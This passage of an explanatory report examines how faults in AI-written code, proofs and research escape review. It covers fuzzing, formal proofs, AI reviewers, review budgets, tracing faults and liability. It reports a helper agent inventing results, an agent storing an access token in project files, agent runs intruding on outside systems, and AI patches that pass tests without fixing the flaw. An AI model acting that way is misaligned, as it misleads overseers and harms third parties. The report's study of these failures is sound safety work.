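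COBALT flagged at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the outputs, and Blain and Noiseux describe 1,055 findings as formally proven exploitable. For a case like this one, though, the proof shows only that some n makes the multiplication go wrong. An attacker may not be able to supply that n, because the rest of the program may limit it. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, while most current computers would do this multiplication with 64 bits and get the right answer.

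Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven selected flaws in small test programs. Four caused memory faults, one let them recover a password and one exposed the contents of a database. Python blocked the seventh attack.

The 55.8% depends heavily on the choice of requests. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography, and all five areas counted equally. The figure is not an estimate for ordinary agent work, because most agent tasks don't involve allocating memory in C, and an agent can usually test and revise its code, whereas these models only answered a request.

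The comparison with other tools used an earlier set of 50 requests, which five models had each answered. Z3 had proven 90 flaws in those 250 outputs. The six tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, together flagged only 2 of the 90. Both matches were coincidental, because Semgrep had flagged a different unsafe function in the same code.

However, the comparison favours COBALT because it uses only the 90 flaws that COBALT selected as ones it could prove. Some of the misses also result from a sensible design choice. CodeQL generally reports an overflow only if it can trace untrusted input to the calculation. This avoids many false alarms, but CodeQL may find nothing in a short function with no visible source of input. Blain and Noiseux don't report how often COBALT flags safe code.

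The study still shows that code can pass six tools without any of them checking its arithmetic. A seventh tool that works the same way would probably not help much.

### Fuzzing code that has already passed review

Ordinary tests use inputs that somebody thought of. A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of inputs, runs the program on them and records any crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for hundreds of open-source projects.

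systemd starts and manages services on many Linux computers. Its developers had run static analysis every day since 2013, and they also use automated tests and tools that detect memory errors in incoming changes. After they adopted OSS-Fuzz in 2018, it still found 58 bugs that year, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020.

Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, looked for the same pattern across 562 projects. They started with 44,102 reports and used the SZZ method to trace about 8,000 bugs to the commits that had probably introduced them. The median bug had been in the code for 324 days when developers fixed it. The median time from the fuzzer's report to a fix was two days, so nearly all of the delay came before discovery, as with the vulnerabilities discussed earlier.

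Keller and colleagues conclude that fuzzing shortens the life of bugs. For comparison, they cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which found that security bugs lasted a median of 438 days. The matching figure for OSS-Fuzz is 303.5 days, and both figures are medians of project medians. The gap of about 134 days is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because the two studies covered different projects and different kinds of bug, and OSS-Fuzz classed only 21% of its bugs as security-related.

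The 324-day figure is also a poor measure of how quickly a fuzzer finds a new bug, because about 47% of the traced bugs existed before the project started using OSS-Fuzz. A bug that had existed for five years when fuzzing began would count as more than five years old even if the fuzzer found it in the first week. An earlier study by Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own detection history and found a median detection time of five days.

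Fuzzers are best at finding crashes. In projects with known vulnerabilities, only 9.2% of the fuzzer's bugs were of the same type as one of those vulnerabilities. This may be because fuzzers miss many important types of bug, such as the one in OpenClaw where an empty list let everyone in, or because developers fix the types that fuzzers find before anyone can publish them as vulnerabilities.

A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would never find the fault in the invoice export. Somebody would have to add a rule, such as one requiring every invoice to appear in the export for the month in which the New York office issued it. The last five hours of December make up 0.7% of the month, so a test with 1,000 random invoice times from that month would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that breaks the rule. As with the agent's own tests, this works only if the rule doesn't contain the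 same time zone error as the program.

AI models can now also search for old flaws. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic reported in late July 2026 that it had spent $100,000 on tokens to find cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic prompted the model to ignore easy findings. At that price, a company could search only its most important systems. The cost per weakness depends on how much of the money was spent on searches that found nothing.

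Such discoveries show that earlier reviews were incomplete, but measuring the depth of those reviews also requires knowing how many flaws they caught. Suppose earlier reviews had removed 95 of 100 flaws, and a new method then found four of the remaining five. Those four discoveries would make the earlier reviews look poor, even though their depth was 95%.

### Reading the record of a research project

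Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied three of the deeper checks to the same work by reading the record, collecting AI reviews and asking experts for a verdict. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from the data a model has learned to handle.

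Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for fixing one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers.

The agent working on data detection concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. According to the record, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. Readers of its paper might assume the search was long. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours.

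Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which was told to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft. The researchers found no sign that the agents had falsified results to make the papers look better. In one run, an agent had saved an access token, a code that works like a password, in the project's files. A token like that can go unnoticed for months before somebody finds and uses it.

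A record is less useful when the agent never noticed it was making a choice. The record of the invoice export might show the agent writing a date comparison in UTC, with no hint that another time zone was possible. Readers also tend to find what they expect, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge about their own analysis. An AI summary saves reading time but can leave out the evidence, as happened in the audit of the overt saboteurs.

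### One model checking another

The research agents' own AI review system never recommended accepting a paper over fifteen rounds, and its final reviews raised many of the criticisms that human experts made later. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and it usually rated the papers "Weak Reject", which was milder than the experts' verdict. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

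In another test, Blain and Noiseux asked five models to each do a security review of flawed code they had written earlier, 89 pieces in all. The models identified 70 pieces (78.7%) as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. Telling the models to write secure code had lowered the share of flawed outputs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. For these models, which are now old, a separate review seems to have been more useful than an instruction to write secure code.

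However, all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that called every one vulnerable would have scored 100%. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues has the same limitation. Both papers given to the AI reviewers were poor, so the results can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. A reviewer that objects to everything doesn't work as a deep check, because people stop reading its warnings.

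Repairs can also introduce new problems. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had Claude models write Python programs for 26 requests, then review and repair them. Static analysis found 42% fewer problems after the repairs, and 57% fewer if the repairing model had also seen the first static analysis report. But 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of problem, so a team should check the repaired version too. The 57% figure may also overstate the benefit, because the same tools produced the report the model saw and graded its repairs.

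*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics. A number theory paper went through 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which found no errors. A system called OSVerify then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. This suggests that a better procedure can matter more than a newer model, but it is a single case, and Liu is involved in OSVerify.

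Repeated reviews by one model may keep missing the same faults, as repeated runs of a test can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 70% of the faults in a program, and that 20% of the faults come from something it doesn't understand, so it misses them every time. A second review by the same model would reduce the share missed only from 30% to about 21%, even if the two reviews were independent for all the other faults. A different check that finds only half the faults would instead reduce it to 15%, if the check's mistakes are independent of the model's.

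A model from another company may have the same weaknesses. The seven models that Blain and Noiseux tested came from five companies, and all seven sometimes left out the same guard against overflow. Models learn from much of the same public code, including its bad practices.

Giving the reviewer different information may help more. A second copy of the model that wrote the invoice export would probably also accept midnight UTC as the end of the month. It would have a better chance of catching the error if it were given the company's accounting rules. It could also write its own export from those rules without seeing the first, and a program could compare the two outputs. This takes more work than a second reading, but the second copy would be less likely to follow the first one's reasoning.

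### When experts have already done the work

The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers had spent months on the questions the agents were trying to answer. They graded the agents' papers as if for a conference, and both were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on data detection, objected to its central inference. The agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which he called "a huge leap". Repeating the agent's experiments would not have exposed the problem, because the numbers were real and the agent had supplied a script that reproduced every result. The agent's mistakes were in what it chose to test and what it concluded, and these are easier to see for somebody who has approached the same question in another way.

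A check like this takes too much expert time for routine use. The experts spent months on their own papers and then needed days for the grading, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two cases. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach. A third run, on the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed many of the same weaknesses.

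Ordinary peer review takes less effort than deeper checks but is much less reliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. An agent's paper could therefore pass peer review largely by luck, especially if its developer submits many papers and reports only those that are accepted.

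### What a formal proof covers

Many mathematicians use Lean, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from its assumptions. People can still be wrong about what the statement means, or about whether a written argument matches the one Lean checked.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

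p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof relies on the factorization p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on neither factor being negative. At x = 0 this expression equals −1, but p(0) is 1, so the factorization is wrong. The claim is still true, because the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty written proof into Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone told only that the proof had "passed Lean" might trust the written version, which is still wrong.

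A proof can also establish the wrong formal statement. For the invoice export, it might show that the program includes every invoice issued between midnight UTC on the first of one month and midnight UTC on the first of the next. That statement would be true, but the annual accounts would still be $310,000 too low. If the statement used New York time instead, the proof attempt would fail and expose the fault, but whoever writes the statement has to know which time zone the company uses.

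Experts often make mistakes in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated into formal language and reviewed. AI audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11. In another 7, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October 2026.

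Formalisation can also expose gaps that other reviews miss. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol translated almost the whole paper into Lean over eight days of continuous work. By the second day, the translation had revealed gaps in two arguments that several AI reviews had approved. The model repaired the gaps, but a later comparison showed that parts of the formal version of the main theorem relied on extra assumptions that the paper had not justified, so the computer had checked a weaker theorem than the one in the paper.

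### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without a formal version could contain errors.

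OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. Either way, OpenAI could have completed the check that found it before publication.

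More errors are likely. Shurui Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Those 11 may not be typical, and a mistake can be anything from a misprint to a broken argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Expert time is scarce here too. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof. If a specialist needed three days for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about nine working years.

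Formal proof could relieve some of that pressure. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that an OpenAI model took 88 hours to find its proposed solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, although many agents worked on that step in parallel.

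Bastounis and colleagues found several places where OpenAI's formal version proves a different result from the written paper. For one estimate, the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function and the formal proof requires five, which makes the formal result weaker. They conclude that Lean has not verified the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

### Spending a limited review budget

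A team can't apply the deepest check to everything, so it should look for checks that prevent a lot of damage at a low cost. A simple rule is to rank them by

priority = chance of a fault × damage × depth ÷ cost of the check

Here, damage means what the fault would cost if nobody found it. The result is the expected damage the check prevents per dollar spent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

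| Task and check | Chance of a fault | Damage | Depth | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forklift register: compare ten dates with the original | 5% | $40,000 | 90% | $50 | 36 |
| Invoice export: run it on a year of realistic invoices | 10% | $50,000 | 60% | $800 | 3.75 |
| New login system: full security audit | 5% | $2,000,000 | 30% | $12,000 | 2.5 |

The register check comes first because it takes little effort and is likely to catch a fault if there is one, though a fault there would do the least damage. The login audit comes last, even though it would prevent the most damage in total.

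That causes a problem if the team has exactly $12,000. Following the ranking, it would spend $850 on the first two checks and prevent $4,800 of expected damage, but it could no longer afford the audit, which would have prevented $30,000. The rule works best when each check costs a small part of the budget.

One solution is to divide the large check. Suppose a $2,000 review of only the code that decides who may log in would find 20% of the faults in the login system. Its priority would be 10. This review and the two smaller checks would together cost $2,850 and prevent $24,800 of expected damage. Extending the review to the full audit would cost another $10,000 and prevent another $10,000 of expected damage, so the extension would only break even. The team should therefore rank several possible checks for each task instead of ranking only the tasks.

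Depth is the number teams are least likely to know. They can estimate it by planting known faults in a copy of the work and counting how many the check finds. This gives a separate depth for each kind of fault they plant, but it is little help in estimating depth for kinds they haven't thought of.

The damage figure should include only damage that a check can still prevent. Checking the invoice export is worth less in January, after the accounts have closed, than it was in November. The team should also reserve some of its budget for random checks to guard against sabotage in low-ranked work.

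The inputs are guesses, so small differences in the ranking mean little. If the chance of a fault in the login system were 8% instead of 5%, the full audit would have a priority of 4 and move ahead of the invoice export. The ten-date comparison would stay first even at a 1% chance of a fault, because its priority would still be 7.2.

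## How late damage comes to light, is traced and is undone

Some faults get past every check a team has the resources to run and are exposed later, often by a visible failure such as a crash. A wrong result with no error message may surface only when a user who knows the right answer complains, and a vulnerability may surface only when an attacker uses it. By then the harm has usually begun. An outside researcher or a later audit can find a fault in time to prevent harm, but the auditor who noticed the gap in the invoice export did so 53 days too late.

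The table compares publicly documented cases. AI systems took part in all of them except the last, which is there for comparison.

| Task | First harm | Discovery | Disclosure | Found by | Timing of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run that intruded on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | To the government, 10 September | Unclear | At once, seen late |
| Misconfigured tests of Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | In a later review | 30 July | Anthropic | At once, seen late |
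| Test of Google's Gemini | May 2026 | By September | Confirmed in September | Unclear | At once, seen late |
| Moving code between files at sketch.dev | 2025 | During the outage | By 14 August 2025 | Its developers | After the task |
| Price settings for Moonwell | 15 February 2026 | Four minutes later | Within days | Its risk manager | After the task, on first use |
| Security patch for LiteLLM | None confirmed | When researchers tested the patch | 2026 | TrendAI | None confirmed |
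| Microsoft 365 repair, without AI agents | 12 November 2026 | During the outage | November | Microsoft | Over three months after release |

### Intrusions that people noticed months later

In the Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini cases, the harm happened while the agent was working, and only the discovery was late. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the intrusion and the report to the government. The discovery came in August, so at least ten of those days passed between the discovery and the report. Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests going back to April, and the company disclosed this at the end of July.

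A simple block on connections to outside systems might have prevented these intrusions. A review of the finished work could not have, but it could still show the victims what had happened.

Even when everyone notices the harm immediately, its cause can remain in dispute. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, after deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed people rather than AI. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) reports that an internal Amazon note on several outages listed generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders would need Amazon's records to determine what part AI played.

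### Harm that came after the task

*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a language model at sketch.dev changed one word while moving code from one file to another. It replaced "break", which ends a loop, with "continue", which starts the loop's next round. The program had previously logged an error and moved on, but after the change it looped forever and the system crashed.

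Tools for reviewing code often show moved code as a deletion in one file and an addition in another. A reviewer then has to compare the two blocks word by word to notice any change made during the move, whereas a program that compared them would find it immediately.

Moonwell is a blockchain lending service that takes cryptocurrency as security for loans. One of the tokens it accepts, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether in February 2026, or about $2,200 at ether's price of about $1,960. New settings left out the conversion from ether to dollars, so Moonwell valued the token at $1.12. This made borrowers' deposits look almost worthless and allowed traders to seize 1,096 tokens for a small fraction of their value. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in debts that the remaining deposits could not cover.

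Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a human contributor's pull request, which lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The co-author listing shows that the model took part, but not which lines it wrote. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) also names the model, but it is an AI-generated summary and adds little independent confirmation. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that senior developers could have made the same mistake.

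Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the model probably made its contribution less than two weeks before the settings took effect on the 15th. Comparing the new price with the market price would have exposed the error before activation. Moonwell had good reason to check, because another mispriced asset had left it with almost $3.7 million in bad debt the previous November.

Researchers at the security company TrendAI reported a vulnerability in LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their systems to AI models. When they examined the patch, they bypassed it in less than a second, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund*. The version history showed that AI had been used to write the patch. Of 4,459 installations that TrendAI could reach over the internet, 65% ran versions older than the patch, and the others weren't fully protected either.

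Attackers were already interested in the flaw. According to Indusface's *CVE-2026-42271*, it was disclosed on 20 April 2026, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 June. It is unclear whether anyone broke in through the gap that the AI-written patch left.

In a milder case, the security company Intruder built a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers. Aviatrix explains that AI-written code in the honeypot accepted each visitor's claimed internet address without checking it, so attackers could insert their own text into the program. Common static analysis tools missed the fault. The fault did little damage because the decoy was isolated from other systems, but the same code in a different program could have exposed files.

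### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 led to speculation about AI-written code. The closest match to a latent fault was at Microsoft. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts that in July, Microsoft released a fix for the servers that handle incoming traffic to Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix was in use worldwide for more than three months before the outage. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

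Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November and attributes none of them to an agent. The leading explanation for one of them, a halt to US flights, was that a new router had overloaded a network. The same blog describes a fault at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Its engineers wrote a script to move secret keys between devices from two manufacturers, and the script cut a key to a single byte, which has only 256 possible values. Nothing in the account suggests AI wrote the script.

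AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that technical teams were rushing to repair flaws that AI tools had found, and that some of the repairs caused failures. *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* (Singh) cites the same explanation from Senator Mark Warner and Anne Neuberger, a former US national security official. This is only a suspicion for most of the incidents. Surfing Complexity found explicit reports of vulnerability repairs for only one incident, at the National Security Agency.

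None of these cases involves a flaw that an agent is confirmed to have introduced, that lay dormant for months and that then caused serious harm. Such cases may be rare, or investigators may lack the records needed to recognise them.

### Tracing a fault to its origin

An investigator needs to know which change introduced a fault, who or what made it, and why. Version history usually shows which change it was. Answering the other two questions requires a record of the exact model version and a log of the session, including the user's request, any standing instructions, the commands the agent ran and the results it received. If the fault is in a dataset, the investigator also needs the original files.

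If the commit that added the invoice export contained the agent's session number, a developer could open that session's log and see whether the agent had considered New York time. But if the company deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have deleted this one on 10 June, more than eight months before the auditor noticed anything. Vulnerabilities in older software often remained hidden for more than four years, so companies should keep logs of important work for at least that long. Logs can contain passwords and personal data, which is a reason to remove secrets and restrict access.

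The log may be on a supplier's computers rather than the customer's. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents require both access to the records relevant to an incident and an independent review. These rights are easier to obtain in the original contract than after an accident.

Good records also help engineers repair systems they no longer fully understand. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* uses "comprehension debt" for a situation where a system fails in a new way and no engineer fully understands it. Engineers may then have to read thousands of lines of code before they can begin a repair. A log that accurately explains why the agent wrote an odd condition can shorten that work.

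Public labels are less reliable than a company's own logs. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI agents in the commits that security advisories cite. Their automatic search linked 498 advisories to agents, but matches with people's names affected 29 of these. For 21 of the remaining 469, the only evidence was an instruction or configuration file for an agent. Such a file shows that a project was set up for an agent, but not that the agent wrote a particular change.

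The other 448 had direct evidence, such as a line crediting Claude, but even that is self-declared. Although Segal and colleagues studied participation in repairs, someone tracing a fault to an agent would have to rely on the same labels.

### Searching for the same fault elsewhere

Agents repeat mistakes, so finding one fault is a reason to look for others. An investigator might start with the rest of the same session, then check other work from the same prompt, and finally everything the same model version produced. The investigator should also check anything people have built on the faulty work, since data faults spread through copies and later calculations.

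Suppose the company with the invoice export merged 12,000 changes in a year. The same model version wrote 3,000 of them, and 140 of those deal with monthly periods. At 15 minutes each, a developer would need 35 hours to check those 140. If one in ten contains the UTC mistake, the developer would find 14 faults.

If only 60% of the agent's changes carry its label, the search would cover about 84 of the 140 and find about eight of the 14 faults. The other six would remain in use, and the company might wrongly believe it had checked all of the agent's changes. Missing labels also limit the Vibe Security Radar's count.

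For this fault, the company could search all its code for monthly date comparisons, which would also find the mistake in code written by people and other models. But faults with the same origin don't always look alike. An agent that invents answers when a tool fails might leave a false survey in one project and a false test result in another, and no text search would connect them. The same is true of a saboteur who plants a different fault each time. In such cases, records of authorship may be the only practical way to narrow the search.

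### Limiting damage from faults that no review found

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users before everyone else. Suppose a program has a million users and a change to it contains a fault that affects one user in 10,000 each day. Releasing the change to 1% of users would produce about one failure a day, with a 95% chance of at least one in the first three days. If somebody notices the failure and traces it before the release is widened, the other 990,000 users never receive the fault.

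This works poorly for faults with rare triggers, such as the one behind Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025, which had no known AI involvement. Google had released the new code region by region two weeks earlier, but the faulty part could run only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), policy data with blank fields later spread worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

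According to the report, the new code had no feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. With one, Google could have activated the feature in a single region first. A staged release like this would have exposed the fault in the invoice export only if the stage had lasted until the end of the year.

A team should know how it will reverse a change and how long that will take. At Moonwell, correcting a wrong price took five days because it required a vote and a compulsory waiting period, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. Such delays protect users from malicious changes, but here the delay let losses continue. Moonwell's risk manager could only reduce the borrowing limit. An emergency power to pause a market, but not to change its settings, would have stopped the losses sooner and kept most of the protection against malicious changes.

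For data, the equivalent is a snapshot, a copy of the data at a particular time. In the forklift example, 210 days passed before a mechanic noticed a wrong date. If the company had kept daily snapshots for 90 days, every remaining copy would have contained the fault. An additional monthly snapshot, kept for several years, would have preserved a clean version. But restoring it would erase the records of every service entered since January.

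Recovery systems can also damage data. Surfing Complexity reports that in one of the November incidents, services at the software company Workday's backup site unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and left inconsistent data. Teams should therefore practise restoring data on a copy before they need to restore a live system.

### Checking old work again

Checks improve, so work that once passed may fail today. In October 2026, companies rushed to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, after an OpenAI model helped find them. Volz and Freedman report in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that on 17 November the start-up Calif announced a critical flaw in Java, which it had found with another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber. Specialists had been examining both languages for decades.

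Suppose a fault has passed its first review and its trigger takes 1,000 days on average to occur. Without further checks, the chance of harm within five years is 84%. Yearly audits reduce this to 47% if each has an independent 50% chance of finding the fault, but to 57% if every audit can find only the same half of all faults. Later audits should therefore use a better tool or different information.

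A fixed date to recheck the work helps because a latent fault gives nobody a reason to look for it. A team could set the date when it merges the work, and recheck earlier if a much stronger tool appears or someone wants to reuse the work for a more important purpose.

More frequent audits also lead to more repairs, which carry their own risks. In an interview with Khaleej Times, *Tech debt coming due* (2026), Cyber Threat Alliance head Michael Daniel says companies used to test repairs exhaustively before installing them but no longer have time, because attackers can now exploit a new flaw within hours or days instead of months. He adds that historically only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities were ever exploited, so not every repair is equally urgent.

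If a flaw has a 5% chance of leading to an attack that costs a company $50 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million. A repair with a 1% chance of causing an outage would be worthwhile unless the outage cost more than $250 million. But Daniel's 5% is the share of flaws that attackers exploit anywhere, so the risk to a particular company is usually much lower. If outsiders can't reach the flaw, testing the repair for a few more days is often sensible.

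AI-written repairs need careful tests. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, as happened with LiteLLM. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

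### What cannot be restored

A company can fix the flaw that leaked data and delete the data from its own server, but it can't retrieve copies held elsewhere. A user can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked medical history.

The effects of a decision can also remain after the fault behind it is corrected. The forklift company can correct its table and reschedule the services it postponed, but it can't reverse any injury from the brake failure in July. If a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong income figure, it can approve a new application a year later, but the house the applicant wanted may have been sold.

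Money can make up for some losses, though often slowly. MEXC describes a proposal to compensate about 181 Moonwell borrowers who together lost $2.68 million. They would receive about $310,000 immediately, less than 12% of the total, and the rest over 12 months from fees and other income that Moonwell had yet to earn.

### Responsibility after years have passed

When a fault surfaces years later, the easiest person to identify may be whoever approved the work. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents can become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that other people helped cause. The developer who merged the invoice export appears in the version history, but the manager who wanted it finished quickly may not. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it.

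The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly treats software as a product. The seller of a defective program can therefore be liable whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It is less clear when the agent's developer would also be liable.

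An injured person has three years to bring a claim from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also bring it within ten years of the product reaching the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

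The longer limit applies only when the injury is slow to appear, however long the fault stayed hidden. Suppose a company releases a program for controlling machines on 1 March 2027, and in June 2037 a fault that had been dormant since the release makes a machine crush a worker's hand. The ten-year limit has passed, and the longer one doesn't apply because the injury was immediate. If the same program had exposed the worker to radiation in 2030 and cancer had appeared in 2040, the worker could still have a claim.

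The directive leaves out many of the losses that agent work can cause. Only people can claim, not companies, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. Privacy violations and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, although other laws may cover them. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It does not treat information as a product, so a false statement in a report or a wrong number in a dataset would generally fall outside it.

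The company with the invoice export would therefore get nothing under the directive for its misstated accounts. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law, which have their own time limits. The directive does cover the kind of damage suffered by a worker injured by the forklift, but a claim based on the table of service dates would probably fail, because the table is information the company prepared for its own use.

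Records also matter in court, where a judge can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A session log can help a company show what it checked, but it can also be evidence that the company ignored a warning.

In many countries, a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. If the manufacturer keeps control of software after release, for example through updates, knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. The company may then find it harder to excuse an old fault that a newer tool could have found.
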